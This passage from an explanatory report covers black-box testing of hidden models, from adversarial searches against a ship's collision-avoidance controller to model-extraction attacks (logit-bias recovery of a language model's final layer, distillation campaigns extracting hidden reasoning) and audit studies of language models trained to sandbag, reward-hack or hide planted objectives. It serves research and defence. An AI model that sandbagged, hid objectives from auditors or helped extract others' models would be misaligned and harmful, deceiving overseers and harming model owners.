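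Each training run covered 10 million decisions, spread over 64 parallel simulations, and took an average of 5.41 days on 64 processor cores. After training, the program caused a collision in 64 to 69 of 100 encounters, with a mean of 66.8 over five runs. Without memory, the same algorithm averaged 65.2 and had the best single run, with 71. With only five runs of each, the difference is too small to show that memory helped. Perhaps the visible positions and commands already contained most of the information the program needed.

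The program had also trained on these 100 encounters, so its score doesn't measure how well it would do on new ones. Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning algorithms with one another but not with random steering, so it is unclear how many of the collisions required learning.

They then changed the collision-avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The trained program, which had caused 68 collisions against the original, now caused 19. After training on 10 million more decisions against both versions, it caused 55. A tester who had used the old program to compare the two versions might have concluded that turning to port was much safer, when the program had just learned to exploit turns to starboard. Every substantial update to a product may therefore require a new search, which at this scale could take several more days of computing.

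The system under test was a simplified set of rules that the researchers wrote for the study, not a trained network or a vendor's secret product. They already knew that it couldn't deal with two threats at once, and they gave the learning program two ships to exploit this weakness. The study shows that a search through FMUs can find a serious flaw without looking inside the controller. It is much weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown flaw in a commercial system.

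A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that a system is safe. In one encounter, the ship under test was much faster than the other two, and two of the three learning algorithms found no collision. The third found one by steering a ship far off its course and then turning sharply. In two other encounters, none of the algorithms found a collision because, Sitorus and colleagues explain, the ships were too slow, too far away or on courses that couldn't meet. They could tell this because they had built the whole simulation. A tester working with a hidden controller often couldn't tell whether a collision was impossible or the search was too weak.

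Random sampling lets a tester put an upper bound on the collision rate. If a tester draws 3,000 encounters at random from realistic traffic and sees no collision, the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A search that steers towards collisions is much better at finding rare failures but gives no such bound, so a careful tester would do both.

Running such a search through a distant proxy would be very slow. Each of the 10 million decisions covered many simulation steps, because the program chose a new waypoint only when a ship came near its last one. If each decision took 100 steps, at 52.5 milliseconds per step, the calls to the collision-avoidance system alone would take about 20 months over one connection, or nine and a half days over 64 in parallel. On a wired local network, 64 connections would need about six hours. An owner who won't hand over a compiled FMU could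 therefore let the tester run the sea simulation on the owner's premises, and use the distant link only to replay particular encounters.

### The tester's risk, and ways to reduce it

A tester who accepts a compiled FMU has to run a program without knowing what it does. In the standalone scenario of *FMI Meets SystemC*, the tester's simulation software loads the model and runs it in the same process as the software itself. Unless the tester takes precautions, the hidden code can do whatever that software can, such as read files or send data over the network. The rest of the simulation may also be confidential, especially if it contains other companies' models.

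Wolf, Schleipen and Frey, in *Secure Exchange of Black-Box Simulation Models using Functional Mockup Interface*, analyse this risk for a vendor who sends an FMU to a large customer. The harm can come from an employee at either company, from either company's computers, or during the transfer between them. In one example, a former employee uses the model to spread ransomware. The paper focuses on the transfer, because companies often send FMUs by email or offer them for download, and someone could replace the file unnoticed.

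Their main remedy is a digital signature. The vendor computes a hash of the FMU, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The vendor then signs the hash with a secret key and attaches certificates that link the key to the company. The customer's software checks all of this before it loads the FMU. It can't get these credentials by calling the FMU, because the call would run the untrusted code. The software should also do this check right before each run, in case someone has changed the stored copy. Wolf and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on an intact FMU, a damaged one, and one that an attacker had altered along with its hash. The prototype accepted only the intact one.

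A valid signature shows who signed the FMU and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the code is harmless, and it doesn't hide the model from the customer. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two companies trust each other and have contracts that settle who is liable. They regard a sandbox as a last resort because sandboxes have bugs. That makes sense between long-standing business partners, but a regulator examining a reluctant company has less reason to trust it. The regulator should probably use a sandbox as well as checking the signature, on a machine with no network connection and nothing else of value on it.

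Remote execution protects both the tester and the model's owner. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) developed a framework for this purpose called FMU-proxy, which keeps possibly malicious code off the tester's sensitive machines and doesn't give the tester a copy of the model. The drawbacks are the delay that Gil and colleagues measured and that the tester has to accept connections from outside.

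If neither side wants to host the other's software, a third party can run the whole simulation. *Secure Simulation in Collaborative Settings via a Functional Mockup Trust Center* (Pfeil, Radermacher and colleagues, 2015) proposes a server with sealed hardware for companies that build spacecraft together. Suppliers would encrypt their models, and only this server could decrypt them. It would isolate the models during the run, erase the decrypted copies afterwards and log every simulation. The proposal includes no attack tests or timings. Its security depends on how well the hardware resists tampering and who runs the server.

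The European project HUBCAP chose ordinary virtual machines at a cloud provider. In *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop*, edited by Fitzgerald, Oda and Macedo (2021), Kulik and colleagues explain that each group of machines has its own network and storage and can't reach other groups. Users work through a web browser. The person who sets up a group can invite guests, who may use the tools and upload files but not download any. An owner could invite a tester as a guest, but users can also read and write files on the machines, so the tester might still be able to examine a compiled FMU there. Kulik and colleagues had not yet settled whether the design is secure, or what would happen if the cloud provider were untrustworthy. *A Cloud-Based Collaboration Platform for Model-Based Design of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also describes a plan to scan all FMUs on the platform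 for malware.

DNV's Simulation Trust Center lets companies share access to a model without sending a copy. In a 2022 pilot with KSOE, a South Korean research institute, DNV used co-simulation results from the platform as evidence for the formal "approval in principle" of a ship's power management system. The platform stored the results in a form meant to prevent tampering. DNV also required assurance of the individual models before it relied on the simulation, and had published a recommended practice for such assurance in 2021.

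That assurance matters even more when the model is hidden. Gomes and colleagues distinguish an accurate simulation, which computes its model correctly, from a valid one, whose model behaves like the real system. A tester can run a sealed FMU correctly and still learn little about the product if the supplier has simplified the controller or packaged an old version. To check, the tester can give the FMU the same inputs recorded from the real equipment and compare the two sets of outputs, without seeing inside either one.

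## Extraction experiments: what answers alone reveal about a model

A tester who sends inputs to a hidden model and records the outputs can sometimes rebuild the whole model. Suppose a ship's controller computes a danger score from three measurements as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b. The three weights and the constant b, called the bias, are secret. The tester sends four inputs:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
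| (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.3 |

The first score is the bias. Subtracting it from the other three gives the weights, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, and the tester can now compute the score for any situation without the owner's help. Any four inputs would have worked if they gave four independent equations for the four unknowns.

Suppose the controller returns only "turn" when the score is above zero and "hold course" otherwise. The tester can take one input that produces each answer, try the point halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. Ten queries locate the switch to within a thousandth of the original distance. Three points located this way, if they don't lie on one line, determine the whole boundary between turning and holding course. The attack takes a few dozen queries instead of four, and it can't reveal the scale of the weights, because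 doubling all the weights and the bias would not change any decision.

### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

In the second case the tester has copied the model's behaviour without recovering its weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2019) distinguishes two aims of such copying. A thief who wants a rival product needs accuracy, meaning that the copy answers correctly. An attacker who wants to study the original, perhaps to find inputs that fool it, needs fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. If the original and the copy each get 90 of 100 questions right, they are equally accurate but could still disagree on as many as 20.

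The strictest goal is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original for every input. Even such a copy doesn't establish what the original weights were, as the toy controller showed.

### Commercial prediction services, 2016

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models on Amazon's and BigML's cloud services. Customers uploaded data, had a model trained on it, and could query the model over the internet. The researchers trained the target models in their own accounts, so they stole nothing and could compare each copy with its original.

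The Amazon models were logistic regressions. These compute a linear score s and turn it into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Anyone can reverse the formula to get, say, a score of 0.4 from a confidence of 0.5987. Extracting a model with d weights and a bias therefore takes only d + 1 queries, as with the toy controller. One Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds.

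BigML's models were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, so there were no equations to solve. Each path through a tree tended to produce its own confidence value, and the researchers used these values to tell the paths apart. They copied one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013. All four copies matched their originals on every input tested. BigML's minimum charge was between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription. At those rates, copying the larger tree would cost between about 40 cents and $20.

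Some attacks also exposed the training data, a risk that an owner who worries only about the weights might overlook. The attacks on Amazon's service revealed summary statistics about the data, and copying another type of model revealed a good deal about individual records.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested the obvious defence of returning labels without confidence values. Their attacks still produced copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times more queries.

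### Small neural networks

For larger networks, the simplest attack is to train a copy on the original's answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this against an image model with several million weights, trained on a billion images, and cut the error rate of the attacker's own model by 10%. Copies made this way never match the original fully, because small random differences in GPU arithmetic are enough to make two training runs produce different models. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time.

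Networks built from ReLUs allow a more exact attack. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a network with a single ReLU might compute 3 × max(0, 2x − 4). Its output is zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. A tester who finds the kink at x = 2 and the slope of 6 beyond it knows the function completely. But 6 × max(0, x − 2) is the same function, so the tester can't tell whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. A larger network has many kinks, and each one reveals information about a particular unit.

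*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier extraction research. In 2019, Milli and colleagues recovered a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit, but they needed its gradients. Jagielski and colleagues needed only outputs, because they estimated the gradients by changing an input slightly and comparing the two outputs. Their copy agreed with the original on every test sample. It also agreed on inputs designed to fool a network, so an attacker could have developed such inputs on the copy and used them against the original. Later researchers extended the method to deeper but still small networks.

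These results should worry the maker of a ship's controller more than the owner of a large language model. DNV's wind-turbine network has only 1,185 weights. A controller of about that size has most of the properties these attacks need if it uses ReLUs and its FMU or proxy accepts any input and returns precise numbers.

### The final layer of a language model

The ReLU attacks don't work on commercial language models. Carlini and colleagues explain that these models are far larger, return less precise outputs, contain components the attacks can't handle, and take in tokens, which can't be changed by a tiny amount. So they attacked only the final layer.

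The layers before the last one turn a prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA-7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Consider a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, where W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these results:

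| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Scores the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The scores for C are twice the scores for A plus the scores for B. The scores for every further prompt would also be a combination of the scores for A and B, because all the scores come from only two hidden numbers. A tester who never sees the hidden numbers can therefore work out that the width is 2.

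Sending n prompts gives a matrix of scores Q = WH, where each column of H holds the hidden numbers for one prompt. The rank of Q, which is its number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed the model's width h, and it equals h once the tester has sent enough varied prompts. Real scores contain rounding errors, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. They got the width right to within one on five of six public models. On GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

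The scores also reveal most of W. In the toy model, the score lists for A and B, written as two columns, equal W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The tester can't work out that matrix, because a model with a different W and correspondingly different hidden numbers would give the same scores. Recovering a layer "up to a linear transformation" means recovering it except for this unknown matrix. For LLaMA-7B, W contains about 131 million numbers, only about 2% of the model's weights, and the unknown matrix contains about 17 million.

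OpenAI's service returned only the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Together, the two features let the researchers reconstruct the full list of scores a few at a time. With OpenAI's permission, they found the widths of five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed all five. Two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding these widths cost $1 and $2, and recovering the final layers cost $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish those widths. The researchers estimated that recovering the final layers of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't try.

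After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. Withholding the probabilities would not have stopped it, because users who can adjust token scores can still find out how large an adjustment changes which token the model picks. Recovering each score this way took 3.7 queries, compared with a quarter of a query when probabilities were visible.

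Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. They left open whether such attacks pose a greater threat than training a copy on a model's answers.

### Distillation campaigns in 2026

The large-scale copying that AI companies reported in 2026 used the second method, called distillation. A developer collects a "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model on them, which requires only the text of the answers, not scores. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

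In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The numbers soon grew. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for five companies:

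| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

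The copiers mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. They especially wanted its reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Some also used Claude to grade their own models' answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its replies as their own, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors so it could train on Claude's answers without querying it directly. Transcripts from a large, ordinary test could be just as valuable to a copier, so an owner should agree with the tester on how to store them and when to delete them.

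Anthropic noticed the campaigns through patterns across accounts. A single prompt could look like a normal request for data analysis, but tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

These figures come from a company that has a commercial interest in stopping the copying and also used them to argue for export controls on chips. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, supports the general account. It names six companies and dates the activity back to at least late 2024. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the copiers' models improved. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*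 (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tested how much more a student model learns from another model's full reasoning than from summaries of it. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student that Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, this shows how much the full reasoning added, but not how much the student gained overall. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tests. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), students trained on the raw reasoning generally did better than those trained on summaries and final answers.

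Both companies therefore hide the raw reasoning, and copiers try to get the model to repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort, which began in early July 2026. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

Newer defences seem to have made extraction much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a reduction in harvested data of around 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The OpenAI figures cover only the hidden reasoning, and a copier can still train on the final answers.

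Copiers can also switch to another model. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relayed a report that Chinese developers were now copying Google's newest models.

### Defences and what they cost an honest tester

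A query limit can protect the weights of a large language model while still allowing most tests. LLaMA-7B has 7 billion weights, which take up about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most 7,500 bits. Ordinary text carries far less, but even at that maximum, the tester would need about 15 million answers to determine the weights. Benchmarks in the survey that Rajore and colleagues cite average about 18,000 test items. A limit of that size would also be well below the number of answers collected in the campaigns in the table, though some useful distillation may need fewer.

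For a small controller, a limit on the number of answers that prevents copying may also prevent the test. The 1,185 weights take up about 38,000 bits at 32 bits each, while a hundred 90-minute encounters with a decision every second produce 540,000 answers. Most of these repeat the previous answer and carry much less than one bit each, but the owner could hardly rely on that for protection, and a rudder angle carries far more information than a yes or no. The search for collisions described earlier needed 10 million decisions, so the owner couldn't distinguish such testing from copying by the number of answers alone.

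Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. If the toy controller returned confidences instead of scores, rounding them to two decimal places would lead the tester to estimate the first weight as 0.895 instead of 0.9. Rounding to one decimal place would give an estimate of 0.81, which further queries could improve. But an honest tester needs the scores too. The X-ray study measured AUROC, which depends on ranking patients by score, and a tester of a ship's controller would like to know how close it came to turning. Blocking queries that combine logit bias with probabilities would interfere less with honest testing, because few tests of behaviour need both at once. Carlini and colleagues found that this makes their attack ten times more expensive.

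Adding random noise to the answers makes the scores less precise for both thieves and testers. If the noise is new each time, either can average it out by repeating the query. In a co-simulation, noise in a rudder command also changes where the ship goes next, so the tester may be unable to reproduce a collision. Carlini and colleagues describe a more targeted kind of noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. It barely changes the model's predictions, so it would hardly affect tests of the model's behaviour, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know the model's size.

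Monitoring avoids some of these losses, but the owner has to examine the tester's questions, which the tester may want to keep secret. It can also block honest work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's filters, which would mean fewer than 18 blocked in a test of 18,000 ordinary questions. It also notes that customers may have to pay for wrongly blocked requests. But a safety tester who checks whether a model can be tricked into revealing its hidden reasoning has to send the same kinds of prompts as a copier, so the filters will probably block nearly all of them.

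Other restrictions affect testers more directly. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research because copiers had often used such accounts to gain access. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users of its newest models can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning from that part. A tester might want to do this to see whether changing one earlier message changes what the model does next. The tester can still edit the message by dropping the model's earlier reasoning, but then the reasoning changes along with the message.

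Most of these defences are designed for anonymous customers. An owner who knows the tester can relax them for the tester's account, under a contract that sets the number of queries and what happens to the answers. That account becomes a target, since the networks that supply copiers already use stolen access keys. The owner should therefore accept the tester's key only from agreed machines and cancel it when the test ends.

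## Audit experiments: what testers find with outputs only and with deeper access

Letting testers see only a model's answers limits what they can steal, but it may also keep them from finding faults. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) noted that outside audits of the leading models had mainly used outputs-only access, and argued that this was not enough. Two years later, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Researchers have also planted faults in models and measured how well auditors find them with different kinds of access.

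### The argument for deeper access

Testers can't try every input, so they pick the ones that seem relevant. Casper and colleagues argue that this misses failures that appear only on unusual inputs. Random sampling can bound how often a model fails, but only if the samples resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

White-box access gives the tester other ways to search. The toy ship with weights 0.9 and −0.4 turns on the input (1, 2), because the sum is 0.1. A tester who knows the weights can calculate that the ship will stop turning once the second number reaches 2.25, while one who sees only "turn" has to try one value after another. Trial and error is easy with two inputs, but an image has many thousands, and a single gradient calculation shows the effect of changing each of them.

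Gradients are less useful for language models, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs-only attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They still want both kinds of attack, because each finds different failures. People tend to write test prompts in ordinary language, while gradient searches also find prompts that look like gibberish.

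The tester can also study the model's internal numbers, called activations. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With outputs only, the tester can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users on many topics, but the chatbot may still pander on topics the tester didn't try. If no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user the chatbot was talking to, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander.

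A tester who can train the model further may bring out abilities that the developer's safety training hid but did not remove. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to training data, documentation and internal test results.

### The case for testing outputs

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), written by a practising auditor, disputes much of this. It argues that auditors have to establish whether a system treats people badly, and that the engineers who fix it should find out why. In this view, a system's internal reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. The piece adds that auditors don't have to guess which inputs are relevant, because companies have records of how their systems treated real people.

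This is a good answer for systems already in use for some time, such as ones that make decisions about patients. It is weaker for a new ship's controller or an unreleased language model, which have no records of past use. It also assumes that a system that passes its tests will behave the same way afterwards.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls outputs-only access the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Tlaie and Farrell favour deeper access, but they also list methods that need only outputs, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards and tests on unfamiliar kinds of data.

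### Contests between human teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send queries.

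The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument but is weak evidence for it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the queries-only team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show how much each helped.

The AI Security Institute ran a longer contest about sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose in a test. Sandbagging could lead a developer to underestimate a model's dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which had two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five language models. Two of them did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm the hidden ability. The other three did not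 sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

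Outputs-only methods had very little success, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. White-box probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but they also falsely flagged honest models. Because the blue team used probes and prompts in the same phase, its score can't be used to compare outputs-only and white-box access directly.

Further training gave the clearest result, with a single correct example from the test being enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so testers couldn't identify a sandbagger from an improvement alone. That matters less to a tester who only needs to know how capable a model is. The owner can also offer such training without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 customers. But the AI Security Institute warns that the method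 may not suit open-ended tasks, because it is hard to write a perfect example for them.

Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. If a method works on two sandbaggers out of two, its true success rate could still be as low as 22% (at 95% confidence). The red team was also trying to fool the blue team, so accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. But hidden abilities may be easier to restore in these models than in one that underperforms for reasons of its own. The contest still shows that a skilled team can spend weeks on a few models and get most of them wrong.

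*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists suppressed abilities among the properties that outputs-only testing can't reliably detect, and the contest results support that. It also lists covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove, which the contest didn't test.

### A benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours

Human contests are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which produced 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a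 run counted as a success if any of them was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Some behaviours, including flattery and self-promotion, showed up in everyday answers, and the investigator found them reliably without additional tools. The table gives its success rates with some of those tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
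| None | Outputs only | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Outputs only | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Outputs only | 53.2% |
| The tester writes the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | Outputs only | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | Outputs only | 34.5–35.0% |
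| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't require access to the model's internals, but the tester had to be able to write the start of the model's answer or drop the chat format altogether, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An owner could let an approved tester do this while keeping the weights secret. The owner would give up far less than with white-box access, although the tester would still collect more answers that could help to copy the model.

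White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. On the easiest group, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best outputs-only tool reached 86.6%. On the two groups trained more strongly against admitting the behaviour, the white-box tools lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. No tool helped much on the hardest group, where the best improved on chat by only 2.1 points.

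One reason is that the investigator often didn't know how to use the evidence. In one case, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts pointed to competitive programming problems. The planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. For a model biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised the investigator's success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. With two of the outputs-only tools, the investigator found that bias in 15 runs of 16.

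Adjusting activations towards honesty hurt the investigation because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Poor results like this may be due as much to the investigator as to white-box access. The investigator, Haiku, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may need less help with their tools.

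Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. The contest at the AI Security Institute suggests that such false positives could be a serious problem.

### When a model explains its own decisions

An auditor can ask a model why it made a decision. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured in *Pando* how much white-box tools add when the model's explanation is true, missing or false. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each input had ten labelled fields, and the rule used between one and four of them. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The task resembles testing a ship's controller that reads a fixed list of measurements and either turns or holds course.

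| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No training to explain | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best white-box tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| A simple program instead of an AI auditor | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The percentages are shares of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points. When the models gave true explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were false, using them led to slightly less accurate predictions than ignoring them, which supports Casper and colleagues' warning that a model's account of its own reasoning can mislead.

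The best white-box tool used gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision. It improved predictions by about four to six points over those made from the ten decisions alone. Most of the other white-box tools added little or nothing. The simple program, which used only the ten decisions, came close to the best tool because Zhong and colleagues had specified what kind of rule it should look for. A tester who knows how a product is supposed to work may therefore need less white-box access.

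White-box access helped most when the auditor saw few of the model's decisions. When the auditor saw three decisions instead of ten and had no true explanation, the best tool added about ten points. An owner who limits queries to prevent copying therefore makes white-box access more useful to the tester.

### What planted faults can show

Researchers plant faults in models so that they know the right answer, but the planting can distort the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the *Pando* models' scores for general conversation were only 85.7% of the original model's. The researchers retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a less damaging method. Results from the logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate numbers into words, improved most in the models that had regained the most general ability. *Pando*'s poor result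 for this tool may therefore come partly from damaged models.

Wang and colleagues planted one of three medical biases in each of 163 models. Each of three white-box tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias more often. For the age bias, one of those tools lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Outputs-only auditing worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. An experiment with only one kind of bias might therefore make white-box tools seem useful or harmful, depending on the bias.

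These experiments cover fewer kinds of fault than the number of models suggests. *Pando*'s 720 models all contain the same general kind of rule, and the 56 models in *AuditBench* share 14 behaviours among them. The experiments are good for comparing tools on those faults, but they provide much weaker evidence about faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that deliberate training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model. Faults from ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find.

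### Detecting swapped models

In all of these experiments, the auditors knew they were examining the right model, but a tester who queries a remote service doesn't know this. The owner may have prepared a special version for the test, or the service may have saved money by switching to a smaller model or a compressed one, whose weights are stored with fewer digits.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that compares a service's answers with answers from a known copy. Suppose each source answers the same prompt twice:

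| Source | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known copy | the ship turned | the ship stopped |
| Service | a ship turned | a vessel turned |

The known copy's two answers match in two of the three word positions, and so do the service's. Comparing each answer from one source with each from the other gives 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1. The score is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. It would be close to zero if answers from different sources were as similar as answers from the same source. To rule out chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates the score each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a score as high as the real one, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

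The test typically caught compression and similar changes 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers to each of about 25 prompts. It caught every complete swap of one model for another, except between closely related Llama models, where it caught about three in four. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released, and each check cost less than $1. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because a badly implemented setting can also cause one.

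Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got less encouraging results with the same test, which caught compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time. On a larger model, it did no better than chance when one answer in five came from the compressed version. Classifiers used to recognise compressed models by their writing were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking models about their size or compression gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

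Token probabilities reveal small changes to a model much better than text does. However, many services don't return them, and they vary somewhat between computers even for the same model. Cai and colleagues see attestation from an enclave as the most robust solution.

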